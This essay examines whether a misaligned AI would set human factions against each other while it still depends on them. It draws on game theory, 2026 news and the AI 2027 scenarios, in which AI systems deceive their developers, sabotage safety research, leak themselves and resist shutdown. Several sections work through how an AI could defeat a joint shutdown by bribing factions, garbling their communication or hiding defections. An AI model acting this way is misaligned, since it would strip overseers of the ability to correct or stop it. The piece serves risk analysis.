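# Why a misaligned AI might exploit human divisions while it still depends on humans

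## What a misaligned AI would need from people, and what divide-and-rule means

The most capable AI systems of 2026 run in data centres that people power, repair and can switch off. Suppose one of these systems had goals that the company that trained it never intended. The people keeping it running would also have the most reason to stop it. Technicians replace its failed parts, factory workers make its memory chips, a grid operator supplies its electricity, and a government can order its owner to withdraw it. Some writers on AI risk think a system in this position would benefit greatly from human quarrels, because people who distrust each other are less likely to agree to switch it off. Whether they are right depends first on what the system would need from people, and for how long.

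A misaligned AI pursues goals that its developers and users did not intend and would reject. An AI can perform badly without being misaligned. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, gives the example of an AI that trades shares. If it misjudges a stock while trying to make money for its owner, there is nothing wrong with its objectives. A misaligned AI is more like an employee who steals from the company than one who gives a bad presentation.

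The standard reason for expecting such a system to seek power is that power helps with almost any goal. An AI can usually achieve more of what it wants if it stays in operation, keeps its goals unchanged and has more money and computing capacity. Carlsmith gives a small example from OpenAI, which trained two teams of AIs to play hide-and-seek in a simulated world with movable blocks and ramps. The AIs were rewarded only for hiding or finding, but they learned to grab the blocks and lock them in place because whoever controlled the blocks tended to win. Locking blocks in a game is very different from scheming in the real world, and some misaligned systems would never seek power. For example, an AI that wrongly cuts off one town's electricity during storms is misaligned even if it doesn't want any more control than it has. Carlsmith estimated the probability of an existential catastrophe from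 power-seeking AI by 2070 at about 5% in 2021, and above 10% a year later.

### Labour, compute and legitimacy

An AI depends on people when it needs things that only they can supply or permit. These are labour, compute (the chips, data centres and electricity the AI runs on) and legitimacy (people's acceptance that the AI may operate, hold its roles and be obeyed). Events in 2026 tested all three. None involved a misaligned AI, but they show who can withdraw each kind of support and how fast.

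One thing a misaligned AI would need from people is labour. In May 2026 more than 48,000 Samsung Electronics employees came within hours of an 18-day strike over their share of the profits from the AI boom. Most of them work in memory chips, which AI processors need for storing and moving data, and Samsung is one of only three large makers (Liu and Seo, 2026, *AI turned Samsung into a $1 trillion company*). The unions reached a tentative deal at the last moment. Before then, according to Kundu in *A Samsung factory strike may push DRAM and NAND prices even higher*, union members had slowed the movement of silicon wafers through the factories within hours of hearing that the strike would go ahead, and memory production had fallen by about 18%. Kundu cites industry observers who expected an 18-day strike to disrupt production for 36 days, because engineers would have had to clean and recalibrate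 everything afterwards.

Even so, the strike would have hurt the AI industry without stopping it. The same observers estimated that it would cut the world's supply of DRAM, the main working memory of computers, by 3–4%. A court had ordered normal staffing for safety work, and Liu and Seo reported that a complete halt was unlikely. Chips already installed also keep working if the factory that made them closes. If chip workers refused to work, they would limit how fast an AI could grow, but they would take a very long time to bring down one that was already running.

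The staff inside data centres could have an effect sooner. IT Brew's *Data centers face shortage of professionals with experience* describes how a transformer failed a test in Thanksgiving week of 2022, and a manager at the operator NTT had to find a spare and arrange the swap without interrupting service. People who can do this are scarce. A late-2026 survey covered in TechRadar's *US data center firms are struggling to fill technician vacancies* found that 53% of operators had trouble filling posts and 39% of posts had stayed open for more than 90 days. If all these workers walked out, the machines would run until something important broke, which might take days at one site and months at another.

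Electricity can be cut off much faster. PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 US states and the District of Columbia, came close to moving data centres onto back-up power during a heatwave in July 2026. The government had given PJM emergency authority to make data centres and other large users run their own back-up generators, as a last resort before cutting customers off. According to the Department of Energy's *Order No. 202-26-33A* (2026), which extended that authority to 7 July, conditions on the evening of 2 July "nearly compelled" its use. Large users get 15 minutes to bring their back-up power online under the procedure PJM (2026) described when it asked for the authority, and the revised emergency manual that PJM (2026) brought into effect on 23 July has the same limit. A data centre can keep running on its own generators until the fuel runs out. The next step is for the grid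 operator to order utilities to disconnect customers. But each grid operator controls only one region, so an AI with copies elsewhere would survive if one operator refused to supply it.

The legitimacy case is the most striking of the three, because the chips, power and staff all stayed in place. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered the AI company Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company switched both models off for every customer to be sure of complying. Washington had never before restricted foreign access to an American company's models so sweepingly, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic shuts down Mythos access after sweeping U.S. order* (2026). The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles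 after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026) cites a person close to the company who said it had 90 minutes to comply. The article also traces the order to a report by researchers at Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic, who had found a possible "jailbreak", a way of getting round Fable's safeguards.

So a government withdrew its permission in an afternoon, but only in part and only briefly. Anthropic's other models stayed available, and the order did not cover OpenAI's models, which had shown comparable capabilities. Access to Fable and Mythos was restored on 1 July, less than three weeks later (Moon, 2026, *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models*). The order worked only because Anthropic obeyed it. If the company or its engineers had refused, officials would have needed some other way to reach the machines.

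### How an AI could get people to work for it

An AI that needs people's work does not need them to share its goals, or even to know what those goals are. Carlsmith lists four ways in which a misaligned system might obtain human labour:

- payment, including payment to people willing to do something illegal;
- promises, for example of wealth, power, health or happiness;
- persuasion, through deception, moral or ideological appeals, or content optimised to convince;
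- coercion, such as physical threats or blackmail.

These make different demands on the AI. To pay people, it needs money, which it could earn by selling goods and services, or steal. A promise requires nothing up front, but the person has to believe that the AI will still be around and able to deliver when the time comes. Coercion gives the victim a reason to go to the police. Carlsmith mentions hacking, buying, renting and manufacturing as ways to get compute, and notes that a single chip factory costs billions of dollars.

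Carlsmith covers setting people against each other elsewhere in the same discussion, under social influence. He suggests that an AI might weaken human institutions by sowing confusion, conflict and mistrust, or might back particular parties, corporations or dictators. He offers these as illustrations and does not rank them. He also cautions that an AI might gain power mostly peacefully, by selling things people want, and that an AI that seeks power in some ways may not be willing to use every available method, since its developers might have trained out the most harmful ones and missed the rest.

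### When the need for people would end

Ajeya Cotra, editor of the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, proposed a test in January 2026 for when AI would no longer need people. Cotra calls a population of AI systems self-sufficient if it could keep making more copies of itself indefinitely after every human suddenly died. The population includes its chips, the industry that makes and powers them, and the robots that build and maintain that industry.

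This is a demanding standard. Just to keep running, the AIs would have to use robots to repair power plants and data centres. To keep growing, they would eventually have to mine high-purity quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and build new data centres and power plants. Intelligence alone isn't enough, because someone must also have already put the AIs and robots to work. If people were still maintaining the power plants when they died, a very capable AI might struggle to build the robots in time, though Cotra allows that it might find a creative solution. Cotra thinks a self-sufficient AI population is more likely than not within ten years.

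A decisive advantage is enough power to win against all human opposition, even if that opposition is united. This is different from AIs being able to maintain themselves, since they might be able to do that and still lose a war against a united humanity. Cotra also finds it plausible that AI systems could effectively take over the world and keep robust control of it while still depending on humans for key physical tasks.

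An AI's need for workers gives them leverage only while they can stop work and the AI cannot force them back. As long as the AI has neither self-sufficiency nor a decisive advantage, people can stop it by refusing to supply it, provided enough of them refuse. If it became self-sufficient first, refusal would no longer be enough and people would have to attack it, so their divisions would still help it. If it gained a decisive advantage first, their unity would no longer determine the outcome, even if the AI still employed many technicians.

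### Divide-and-rule, and the claim in full

Divide-and-rule means gaining or keeping power by exploiting or creating splits among others so that they do not unite. Here, the others are factions, which are human groups able to act as one, such as states, companies, parties, agencies or groups of employees.

Exploiting an existing split can take very little effort. Anthropic had already clashed with the Pentagon earlier in 2026, and it had competitors that the June order did not affect. An AI that wanted to profit from such a situation might only have to work harder for one side, or give it accurate information that embarrassed the other. Giving true information to a side that wants to hear it may leave nothing suspicious. Creating a new split is harder, because the AI would have to turn people who trusted each other into opponents, for instance with a forged message or an invented betrayal,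 and an investigator can find a forgery.

Coalitions also fall apart without anyone trying to divide them. Two weeks after the Samsung deal, Fan (2026), in *Samsung's biggest union loses majority status after bonus talks*, reported that the union had lost its majority after a sharp drop in membership, which could fragment future negotiations. Anyone hoping for a weaker union benefited, but only those who work to cause a split or keep it open are practising divide-and-rule. The distinction matters for AI because a system could benefit from human rivalry for years without having any strategy.

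The claim under examination is that a misaligned AI would have most to gain from divide-and-rule while it still depends on people. Written out as premises, it runs like this:

1. A misaligned AI would have reason to keep the power it has and to gain more.
2. For some meaningful period, it would depend on people for labour, compute and legitimacy.
3. During that period it would have no decisive advantage, so that factions refusing together could stop it.
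4. Factions refusing separately could not stop it, because others would go on supplying what it needs.
5. The AI could make a joint refusal less likely by using or creating splits, at an acceptable risk of exposure.
6. This would serve it better than the alternatives open to it at the time, and would be worth more to it then than later.

If all six premises hold, the conclusion follows, but some are less secure than others. The 2026 cases lend some support to the fourth, since SK Hynix and Micron would have kept making memory during a Samsung strike, and OpenAI kept serving customers while Anthropic's best models were off. But that premise could fail for an AI that relied on a single company or government, because that company or government could stop it alone. The fifth requires the AI to have real political skill and to use it while its owners may be reading its messages. The sixth is a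 comparison, so judging it requires looking at the alternatives to divide-and-rule as well.

Three views challenge the claim. The first is that a dependent AI would do better to be useful to everyone, because every faction would then want to keep it running and there would be no plot to discover. The second is that human rivalry would help the AI without any strategy on its part, so it would have little reason to risk stirring up more. The third is that the AI will depend on humans too briefly for any of this to matter.

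## The case that division matters most while the AI still needs people

If an AI needs people to keep it running, those people have power over it. *Power-Dependence Relations* (Emerson, 1962) bases a general theory of power on this link between dependence and power. Emerson, a sociologist, objected to calling someone powerful without saying over whom, because the same person can dominate one neighbour and defer to another. The theory's main equation, Pab = Dba, means that A's power over B equals B's dependence on A. B's dependence rises with how much B wants what A can provide and falls with how easily B can get it elsewhere.

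Suppose an AI runs entirely in one company's data centres and nobody else can host it. The company has almost total power over the AI. If a second company offers to host it, the first loses much of that power, even though it still owns the same machines.

Emerson gives the example of two children who have only each other to play with. A third child moves into the neighbourhood and befriends one of them, who now has a choice of playmates and slowly starts to get its way with the other. The weaker child can restore the balance by caring less about playing, finding other friends, making itself more valued, or forming a coalition with the newcomer so that the stronger child has no other playmate to turn to. Emerson saw the same process in workers forming unions.

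Some of these options would suit a dependent AI better than others. It couldn't do much to reduce its need for electricity. It could make people value it more by being useful, which is what the main rival view recommends. It could also look for more suppliers. Humanity as a whole is far stronger than a dependent AI, but a single supplier may not be, because the AI can turn to another. If the suppliers formed a coalition, the AI would lose those alternatives, so it has a reason to keep them from forming one. Emerson wrote about coalitions as a move by the weak against the strong, so the claim that the AI has this reason is an inference from the theory.

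### How an outsider can break up cooperation

The AI would also need a way to keep its suppliers from cooperating. *Divide and Conquer* (Posner, Spier and Vermeule, 2010) treats the maxim as a loose name for several tactics and sorts them using two games, the stag hunt and the repeated prisoner's dilemma. To both games it adds an outsider who doesn't play but would suffer if the players cooperated. The outsider can sabotage the players' communication, bribe them or penalise them. A misaligned AI facing a joint shutdown would be in the outsider's position.

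In a stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag together or a hare alone. In a version from The Volokh Conspiracy, a law blog, the stag is worth 10 to each hunter, a hare is worth 8, and someone who hunts the stag alone gets nothing. Shutting down an AI could be similar. Two governments might both prefer a joint shutdown to carrying on as they are, but if only one stops using the AI, it loses a valuable service while the AI keeps running in the other country.

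Each hunter should go for the stag only if the chance that the other will do the same is above 80%, because 80% of 10 is 8. That gives an outsider several cheap ways to spoil the hunt:

- If it garbles the hunters' messages so that their confidence drops from 90% to 75%, both will hunt hares, although both would still rather have the stag.
- If it adds 1 to the value of a hare, they need to be 90% sure of each other.
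- If it fines anyone who hunts the stag alone 5, they need to be about 87% sure.

A bribe of slightly more than 2 is enough to make a hare worth more to a hunter than a share of the stag. The outsider needs to bribe only one hunter, because the other can't catch the stag alone.

A prisoner's dilemma is harder for the players. Each has an incentive to do the antisocial thing whatever the others do, even though everyone would be better off if they all cooperated (Global Anticorruption Blog, *Corruption Is Not Mainly an Assurance Problem*, 2019). Shutdown would be a prisoner's dilemma if every government most wanted to be the only one still using the AI. Trust wouldn't help then, because a government that was certain the others would stop would have even more reason to continue.

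Cooperation can still survive if the players meet repeatedly, because a player who cheats can expect the others to retaliate later. Suppose two players get 3 each per round when they cooperate and 1 each when they don't, while someone who cheats a cooperative partner gets 5. If one act of cheating ends the cooperation for good, each player does better by cooperating as long as the next round matters at least half as much as the current one. If an outsider adds 2 to the cheat's payoff, that threshold rises from a half to two-thirds. If the outsider instead hides the cheating so that the partner takes two rounds to notice, the threshold rises to about 71%.

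Laboratory evidence suggests that people cooperate more when they can respond quickly to each other. In *A Continuous Dilemma*, the median rate of mutual cooperation was about 90% in most cases when people could change their move at any moment during a 60-second prisoner's dilemma. It was less than half as high when they could move in only eight periods, and close to zero when they played once. So an AI might be able to undermine an agreement to stop using it without bribing anyone, by helping governments conceal which of them were still running it.

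Bigger groups can be easier to exploit. *Exploiting Plaintiffs through Settlement* (Spier and Che, 2008) analyses a defendant who makes separate take-it-or-leave-it offers to people suing over the same harm. Going to court has fixed costs, so each plaintiff worries about carrying on after the others have settled. They accept less in total than their claims are worth, and the loss grows with the number of plaintiffs. The plaintiffs can protect themselves by making payments to each other, voting on offers, or promising in advance to refuse any deal that favours some of them. Factions negotiating with an AI could do all of these things.

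A promise is sometimes enough to exploit a division. *Game Theory As A Dark Art* describes an "evil plutocrat" who wants Congress to pass a law that everyone hates. The plutocrat announces that, if the bill fails, a huge donation will go to whichever party gave it the larger share of its votes. If one party votes solidly against the bill, the other can win the money with a few votes in favour, so each has a reason to provide more votes than the other. The bill passes, so the plutocrat pays nothing. An AI would find it hard to copy this exactly, because the donation is due only if the plutocrat loses, and an AI that has lost may be switched off. To keep such a promise, it would need surviving copies or a person holding the money.

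### A ruler whom nobody dares to challenge

Acemoglu, Robinson and Verdier (2003), in *Kleptocracy and Divide-and-Rule*, developed a fuller model of a threat that costs nothing to make. The three economists wanted to explain how rulers such as Mobutu Sese Seko, who plundered the Congo for 32 years, could last so long with so few supporters. Their model has a ruler and two groups of producers, who can remove the ruler only if both agree. Each period runs like this:

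1. The ruler announces a tax rate and any payments for each group.
2. Either group may propose removing the ruler. If neither does, the announced policy goes ahead.
3. If one group makes the proposal, the ruler can make a new offer before the other group answers.
4. If the other group agrees to the removal, the two groups govern together from then on and pay no tax. If it refuses, the ruler stays, carries out the new offer for that period, and then returns to the old policy.

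The ruler's best offer in step 3 is to tax the challengers at the rate that raises the most money, leave the other group untaxed, and give that group everything available.

An example with invented numbers shows why this works. Suppose each group gets 100 per period when it pays no tax. At the ruler's preferred rate of 50%, each group gets 25, because people keep less of what they earn and also work less. The ruler collects 50 from each group. If one group rebels and the other stays loyal, the loyal group gets 150 in that period, which is its own untaxed 100 plus the 50 taken from the rebels. Afterwards it goes back to 25 per period. If it had joined the rebellion, it would have had 100 in every period.

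Loyalty therefore appeals only to people who care much more about the present than the future. With these numbers, the bribe works on a group that values a payoff in the next period at no more than 40% of the same payoff now. If the ruler also has 100 in foreign aid to give away, that limit rises to two-thirds.

The potential rebels can work this out beforehand. They expect the other group to take the money, so they never rebel and the ruler never has to pay. Both groups go on paying 50% tax, even though together they could get rid of the ruler at any time.

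A ruler has to treat groups better when they are more patient. If the groups value the next period at 60% of this one and there is no foreign aid, the ruler has to cut the tax to about 18%, but still stays in power. Only a ruler who has made such concessions can threaten extra punishment, because a group that rebels would have its tax raised from 18% to 50%. Where everyone already pays 50%, a failed rebellion leaves the rebels no worse off, and groups stay quiet because they expect to fail.

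Real kleptocrats did punish and pay people, and Acemoglu and colleagues suspect their model would produce the same behaviour if it included some uncertainty. They describe Nguza Karl-i-Bond, an early opponent of Mobutu who became foreign minister. A court sentenced him to death for treason in 1977. He was prime minister two years later, in exile by 1981, and ambassador to the United States by 1985. Mobutu paid for this system with copper, diamonds and foreign aid. The model fits their other case less well, since Rafael Trujillo ruled the Dominican Republic for three decades without large mineral wealth or much aid.

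A ruler can also buy support before anyone rebels. Cason and Mui (2012), in *Coordinating Resistance through Communication and Repeated Interaction*, study a game in which a leader takes 6 from one of two people. Half of this is wasted, and the leader keeps 2 and gives 1 to the other person. The two can stop the leader only if both resist, and resisting costs each of them something. If the leader robs both, they are in a stag hunt, where each gains from resisting if the other does too, so they might resist together. If the leader robs one and pays the other, a self-interested beneficiary won't resist, so the victim has no reason to try. Playing repeatedly can help the two people trust each other, but it also lets the leader punish a beneficiary who resists by robbing them next.

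### Which of these conditions would hold for an AI

The kleptocracy model requires several conditions, some of which a dependent AI would meet more easily than others. The most basic is that no single group can remove the ruler. Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models didn't meet this condition in June 2026, when one company switched them off on one government's order. An AI with copies in several countries would meet it if those countries' governments didn't obey each other.

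The ruler must also be able to respond before the second group decides. Officials planning to shut down an AI could meet in person, keep the plan off their computers and cut the power without warning, leaving the AI no chance to make a counteroffer. Even 90 minutes, the time Anthropic reportedly had to comply, could be a long time for a system that can write to thousands of people at once. But the AI would first have to learn of the plan and have an unblocked way to send messages.

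An AI that still depends on people could easily treat groups differently. It could give one customer its best work and another slower or slightly worse work, and the second customer might never find out. Large bribes would be harder to fund. A ruler can tax the rebels and give the proceeds to the loyal group, but a dependent AI cannot tax anyone, so it would have to rely on what it could earn, steal or do for people.

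The kind of benefit the AI offered each faction would matter as much as the amount. In the model, foreign aid always helps the ruler because it stops when the ruler falls. Rebels would inherit the country's mines, however, so more mineral wealth strengthens a ruler only if the groups are short-sighted, and otherwise makes rebellion more tempting. An AI's data centres are like mines, because people would still own the chips after a shutdown and could run something else on them. A service that no other system could provide is more like foreign aid, because it would end if the AI were shut down. The AI would therefore do best to offer each faction a benefit of this second kind.

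Some factions might well be short-sighted enough to accept. A company about to lose its main customer or a government losing a war may care little about what happens in five years. But letting a misaligned AI stay in power could do far more harm than a heavy tax, and the harm could be permanent, so even an impatient government might turn down the bribe if it understood this. The groups in the model also know exactly what the ruler takes from them, but a misaligned AI would probably try to keep people from finding out that they had a common problem, in which case concealment rather than division would protect it.

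A more productive group is harder to buy off because it gains more from getting rid of the ruler. Acemoglu and colleagues note that this could reverse if the ruler made the counteroffer after both groups had agreed to rebel, because the ruler could then approach whichever group was cheaper. An AI would probably find it easiest to win over a faction that relied on it heavily and had no good substitute.

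### When division pays in bargaining

How much an AI gains from dividing its suppliers depends on how many of them it needs. The Shapley value, a standard way of sharing out what a group produces, makes this easy to calculate. Each member's share is the average of what it adds when it joins, taken over every order in which the members could join.

Suppose an AI and n factions can produce a surplus of 100, but only if at least k factions support the AI. The AI's Shapley value is the average amount it adds when the AI and the factions join in random order. It adds 100 if at least k factions have joined before it, and nothing otherwise. The AI is equally likely to join in any of n + 1 positions, and in n − k + 1 of them enough factions have already joined, so its Shapley value is 100(n − k + 1)/(n + 1).

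With three factions, an AI that needs only one of them gets 75, because it adds the full 100 unless it arrives first. If it needs two, it gets 50, and if it needs all three, it gets 25. If the factions bargain as a single bloc, there are only two parties, and neither can produce anything without the other, so the AI gets 50 however many factions it needs.

So the AI gains 25 from division when the factions are substitutable, meaning that any one of them could supply what it needs. Division makes no difference when the AI needs two of the three. When it needs all three, each has a veto (the power to stop the AI by refusing to cooperate), so division leaves the AI 25 worse off and it would prefer its suppliers to merge. The effect grows with the number of factions. With ten, an AI that needs any one of them gets about 91, and an AI that needs all ten gets about 9. In general, division helps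 the AI only if it needs half of the factions or fewer.

This weakens the claim that division is most useful throughout the period of dependence. A new AI that runs on one company's machines under one government's laws has little to gain from quarrels between the two, because either can stop it from operating. It would do better to find other hosts first. An AI can also have several possible suppliers for one need and still be stopped if any need goes unmet. It might get memory chips from any of three large makers, so rivalry among them would help it, but it needs chips, electricity and permission to operate at the same time. A dispute that made all the chip makers refuse to sell to data centres would hurt it.

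### The odds of a joint shutdown

The factions may want to stop the AI rather than bargain with it. Suppose a shutdown works only if every faction joins, and each joins with probability 0.9, independently. With three factions, the shutdown works 73% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). With ten, it works only 35% of the time. If the AI could lower each faction's probability to 0.8, those figures would fall to 51% and 11%. If it could keep even one faction from joining, the shutdown would fail.

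The two calculations fit together because an AI that can survive on k of n factions keeps going until n − k + 1 of them refuse. For three factions that are each 90% likely to refuse, the results are as follows.

| Factions the AI needs | Its share if they bargain separately | Its share if they bargain as one | Refusals needed to stop it | Chance of stopping it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 3 | 75 | 50 | 3 | 73% |
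| 2 of 3 | 50 | 50 | 2 | 97% |
| 3 of 3 | 25 | 50 | 1 | 99.9% |

These numbers are illustrative and depend heavily on the assumptions. If eight refusals out of ten were enough, for example, the chance of success would be 93% instead of 35%. Real factions also respond to each other's decisions. If the United States refused, a dozen allies might follow, and an AI-caused disaster could make every government more willing to act at once. But one prominent defection could persuade the rest to give up.

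The bargaining example assumes that all factions are equally important and that everyone keeps their agreements. It also fixes the surplus at 100, even though a serious conflict between factions could destroy the factories and power stations the AI relies on. Neither example includes the risk that people catch the AI stirring up trouble and unite against it. Models that include more of these factors can give the opposite result. The Duck of Minerva, a blog on international politics, discusses one by the political scientist Brenton Kenkel, in which a conqueror demands tribute from several groups and generally gains nothing by creating divisions among them.

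### A scenario in which a shut-down AI turns to rival states

The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) combines many of these ideas in a single fictional scenario. It is specific enough to show where the reasoning is strong and where it depends on a guess, but it is not evidence that a real AI would act this way.

In the story, the American company OpenBrain builds an AI called Agent-4, which secretly works against the people who made it. Researchers become suspicious in September 2027, someone leaks their memo, and the US president orders the company to shut Agent-4 down. By then China has stolen a copy with Agent-4's hidden help. The Chinese developer soon freezes its copy too, but Agent-4 has already sent itself to some cryptocurrency-mining sites and small cloud providers around the world, where it survives with very little compute. The US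 and China can do without it because each has another AI that is nearly as good.

Most other countries have no such alternative. In November Agent-4 publishes its own weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so that any government with enough computers can run it. It then contacts leaders in several dozen countries and tells them that the US shut it down for refusing to be a tool of American dominance. It admits that they have reason to doubt it, but argues that they should trust the US even less. It promises that they can watch what it does and switch it off whenever they like, and warns that if they decline its help, the countries that accept will leave them behind. It looks for allies who already resent the strongest power, as Hernán Cortés did when he fought the Aztecs alongside their local enemies.

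Emerson's theory would predict this choice of audience, since the countries with the fewest alternatives are the most likely to host Agent-4. The warning about being left behind also puts them in something like a prisoner's dilemma, because a country that turns Agent-4 away gives its rivals an advantage.

The US then makes a counteroffer, as the ruler does in the kleptocracy model. It sets aside 15% of its AI compute for countries that let American inspectors check their large data centres for Agent-4, and offers its closest allies limited votes on major AI decisions. Countries that host Agent-4 face trade restrictions and the expulsion of their diplomats. Many governments accept the offer. More than a dozen, including Russia, Iran, Brazil and India, refuse the inspections and start using Agent-4 for low-stakes tasks, which is enough for an AI that can survive on any one host.

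Agent-4 then makes its hosts more desperate by secretly helping hackers and criminal gangs, and some governments turn to it for protection. Together with Deep-2, the leading Chinese AI, it spreads anti-American messages online. As tensions rise, many countries give it control of targeting for drones and missiles. Even then, the two AIs estimate only a 10% chance of taking over the world, and much of that chance depends on turning humans against each other.

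They push for conflict anyway because they expect to get weaker. The US has far more compute, and its own AI, Elara-3, will soon be well ahead of them. Iran attacks an American company's data centre in the United Arab Emirates, but the US limits its retaliation and the wider war doesn't happen. The two AIs then settle for a secret deal with Elara-3 that gives them three-quarters of outer space. So in the story, division gives Agent-4 a strong bargaining position rather than a takeover. The two AIs are short of time because of a rival AI. A misaligned AI without such a rival might be able to wait, and would have less reason to take a 10% chance.

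The 10% is a figure that Steven, the scenario's author, gave to fictional characters, not one he calculated. He also assumed that AI persuasion and manipulation would play a larger part than in *AI 2027*, the group's earlier scenario. That assumption favours a strategy of turning people against each other. The timing is uncertain too, since 2027 was not the group's median forecast for superhuman AI. In the scenario, the American inspections work only because researchers have found a reliable way to recognise Agent-4 on other people's computers, which Steven marks as highly uncertain.

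Daniel Kokotajlo, who helped select the events, finds their pattern "a bit too fast and a bit too optimistic", although similar things often happen in the group's tabletop exercises. Kokotajlo suggests that the US might have kept racing and won, or a third world war might have broken out. Steven also thinks the final deal could plausibly have collapsed, leading to a world war and an attempted takeover. Steven chose the version in which the deal holds largely because it was easier to model.

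## The case that a dependent AI would do better to be useful to everyone

Agent-4 approaches rival governments only after Washington has ordered its shutdown. An AI that people still trust can instead do good work for every faction, give none of them a reason to switch it off, and wait until it no longer needs them. If that would work, setting people against each other would risk their trust for very little gain.

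### Patience and the treacherous turn

The best-known description of this strategy is in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. An extract, *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, describes a scenario in which self-driving vehicles and military robots cause fewer accidents over the years as they get smarter, so people conclude that smarter AI is safer. Researchers then test a much more capable system in a closed environment, see it behave well, and let it out. But a dangerous system could also behave well in the test if it were clever enough, so passing proves little. In what Bostrom calls the treacherous turn, an AI cooperates while it is weak, then strikes without warning once it is strong enough to pursue its own goals directly.

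The AI doesn't have to plan this from the start. Bostrom gives the example of an AI whose goal is to make its sponsor happy. At first it can do this only by giving helpful answers and earning money. Once it is intelligent enough, it sees that electrodes in the sponsor's brain would work better, and it may hide the idea until nobody can stop it. Its earlier helpfulness was sincere, so there was no plot to detect at that stage.

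Bostrom also considers an AI that doesn't mind being shut down, because it expects its programmers to build a replacement with similar goals. It might malfunction in a way that reassures the engineers who examine it, so that they trust the next system more. Such an AI would have little reason to turn people against each other to stay switched on.

### Agent-4 stays where it is

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025) tells the original story of Agent-4. By September 2027, OpenBrain is running 300,000 copies of it to do AI research. Agent-4 is misaligned, but it doesn't try to escape from its data centre. As long as it appears aligned, OpenBrain will trust it with more and more, including the design of its successor, Agent-5. Agent-4 plans to make Agent-5 loyal to Agent-4.

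Kokotajlo and colleagues think an AI would usually lose more than it gained by escaping, since people would eventually notice, but they admit they could be wrong. An AI might not know how to give its successor the right goals. It might also lose little by being caught, because a company in a race could retrain the remaining copies hastily and badly. And escaped copies could move faster, since they wouldn't need human approval.

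In the story, Agent-4's patient strategy almost fails. Agent-3, an older AI that helps to monitor Agent-4, finds that adding random noise to copies of Agent-4 makes them better at some safety research, as if they had been using some of their ability to sabotage the work. Human researchers hear of this and circulate a warning. A committee of company and government representatives then decides whether to keep using Agent-4, and the story splits into two endings that depend on how two people vote. In one, the committee votes 6–4 to continue, with a Chinese competitor only two months behind. In the other, it votes 6–4 to slow down. Researchers then stop the copies from sharing memories, question them separately and catch them contradicting each other, and OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down. Kokotajlo later admitted, in a comment on the AI Futures Project's follow-up scenario, that Agent-4 accepting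 this shutdown without a fight was a flaw in the story.

In the ending where Agent-4 survives, Agent-5 gains power mainly by being useful. Senior officials and members of Congress talk to it for hours a day. By December 2027 it could plausibly attempt a coup, but humans could probably still shut it down, so it works through existing institutions and breaks the rules only when it is extremely sure of getting away with it. It aims to acquire resources from far beyond Earth, so a delay of a few years hardly matters, while a failed coup could end its chance of getting them.

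Agent-5 does exploit division later, in 2028, when it convinces the US military that China is building terrifying new weapons. The Chinese AIs make the same argument about America in Beijing. Both countries respond by creating AI-run industrial zones, which are producing a million robots a month by the end of the year. The AIs don't want a war, and in 2029 they propose a peace deal that secretly serves the AIs on both sides.

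In Kokotajlo and colleagues' account, humans probably lost their last chance to control the future in December 2027, before this arms race began. The AIs still needed human workers, but people could no longer realistically stop them. So in this story, division is most valuable to the AIs later than the claim under examination suggests. The story is fiction, and it has versions in which the crucial vote goes each way, so it shows how patience might work but not how often it would.

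### What division could cost

An AI that stirs up conflict may damage the supply chains it depends on. In *AI 2027*, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC still makes more than 80% of American AI chips in August 2027. China is falling behind in the AI race, and hawks in Beijing urge action against Taiwan. If an AI in an American data centre inflamed this rivalry, it might help cause a blockade or an invasion that cut off the supply of chips from Taiwan. If the AI then wanted to grow or needed replacement chips, it would have to wait for other factories to make them.

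War would also disrupt trade in everything else. Kokotajlo and colleagues estimate that the robot economy of 2028 would double in about a year if it had to supply itself. It grows faster than that because it can buy goods from the human economy and reuse its equipment. An AI might therefore want a healthy human economy even after it had robots of its own.

How much a conflict would harm the AI depends on what gets damaged. In the follow-up scenario, Iran attacks a data centre that belongs to Elaris, the company behind Agent-4's strongest rival. Agent-4 loses nothing in the strike and could gain time. But an AI would have to be confident that it could steer a conflict this way, and the other side might retaliate against the machines the AI was using.

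Another danger is that people would unite against an AI they caught causing trouble. Even without any such plot, the news that Agent-4 may be misaligned leads European leaders to hold summits demanding a pause, and India, Israel, Russia and China join in. China later offers unprecedented concessions in return for a treaty, but the American president, whose government is the only one that could switch the AI off, turns it down because the US is winning. An AI that a single government can stop has to keep that government's trust, whereas one with many possible hosts might survive even if most of them turned against it.

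An AI can also gain far more from broad approval than from one side's favour. In the story, American companies have 70% of the world's AI compute in August 2027 and China has 10%, which leaves about a fifth for everyone else. An AI that both the US and China had rejected would have to compete for part of that fifth. Being trusted by everyone is particularly valuable if each faction has a veto, since that was when division hurt the AI in the earlier bargaining example.

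But an AI may not be free to serve everyone. A government at war is unlikely to want its best AI helping the enemy. It can forbid a company to offer everyone the same service, as the US did in June 2026 when it barred foreigners from two of Anthropic's models. The AI then has to accept the favour of one side or find a way round the restriction.

### When a ruler gains from divided subjects

Political scientists have studied a similar trade-off in human rulers. A Duck of Minerva post about Brenton Kenkel's work calls divide-and-conquer a "second best strategy". A conqueror does well to turn groups against each other if they are already divided, but would generally prefer a united population, because people who are fighting each other produce less to take.

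That post discussed an early working paper. The published version, *Social Conflict and the Predatory State* (Kenkel 2023), makes the exception to this rule much more prominent. Division hurts a ruler who lives off people's work, but helps one who lives off something they don't produce, such as oil.

Kenkel's basic model makes these assumptions:

- The ruler sets one tax rate for several groups of equal size.
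- Each group divides a fixed amount of labour between producing goods, resisting the ruler and fighting the other groups.
- Resistance lowers the tax that everyone actually pays, so each group benefits from the others' resistance.
- Fighting changes only how the groups share what the ruler leaves them.
- The groups choose at the same time, know how effective each activity is, and cannot make binding agreements.

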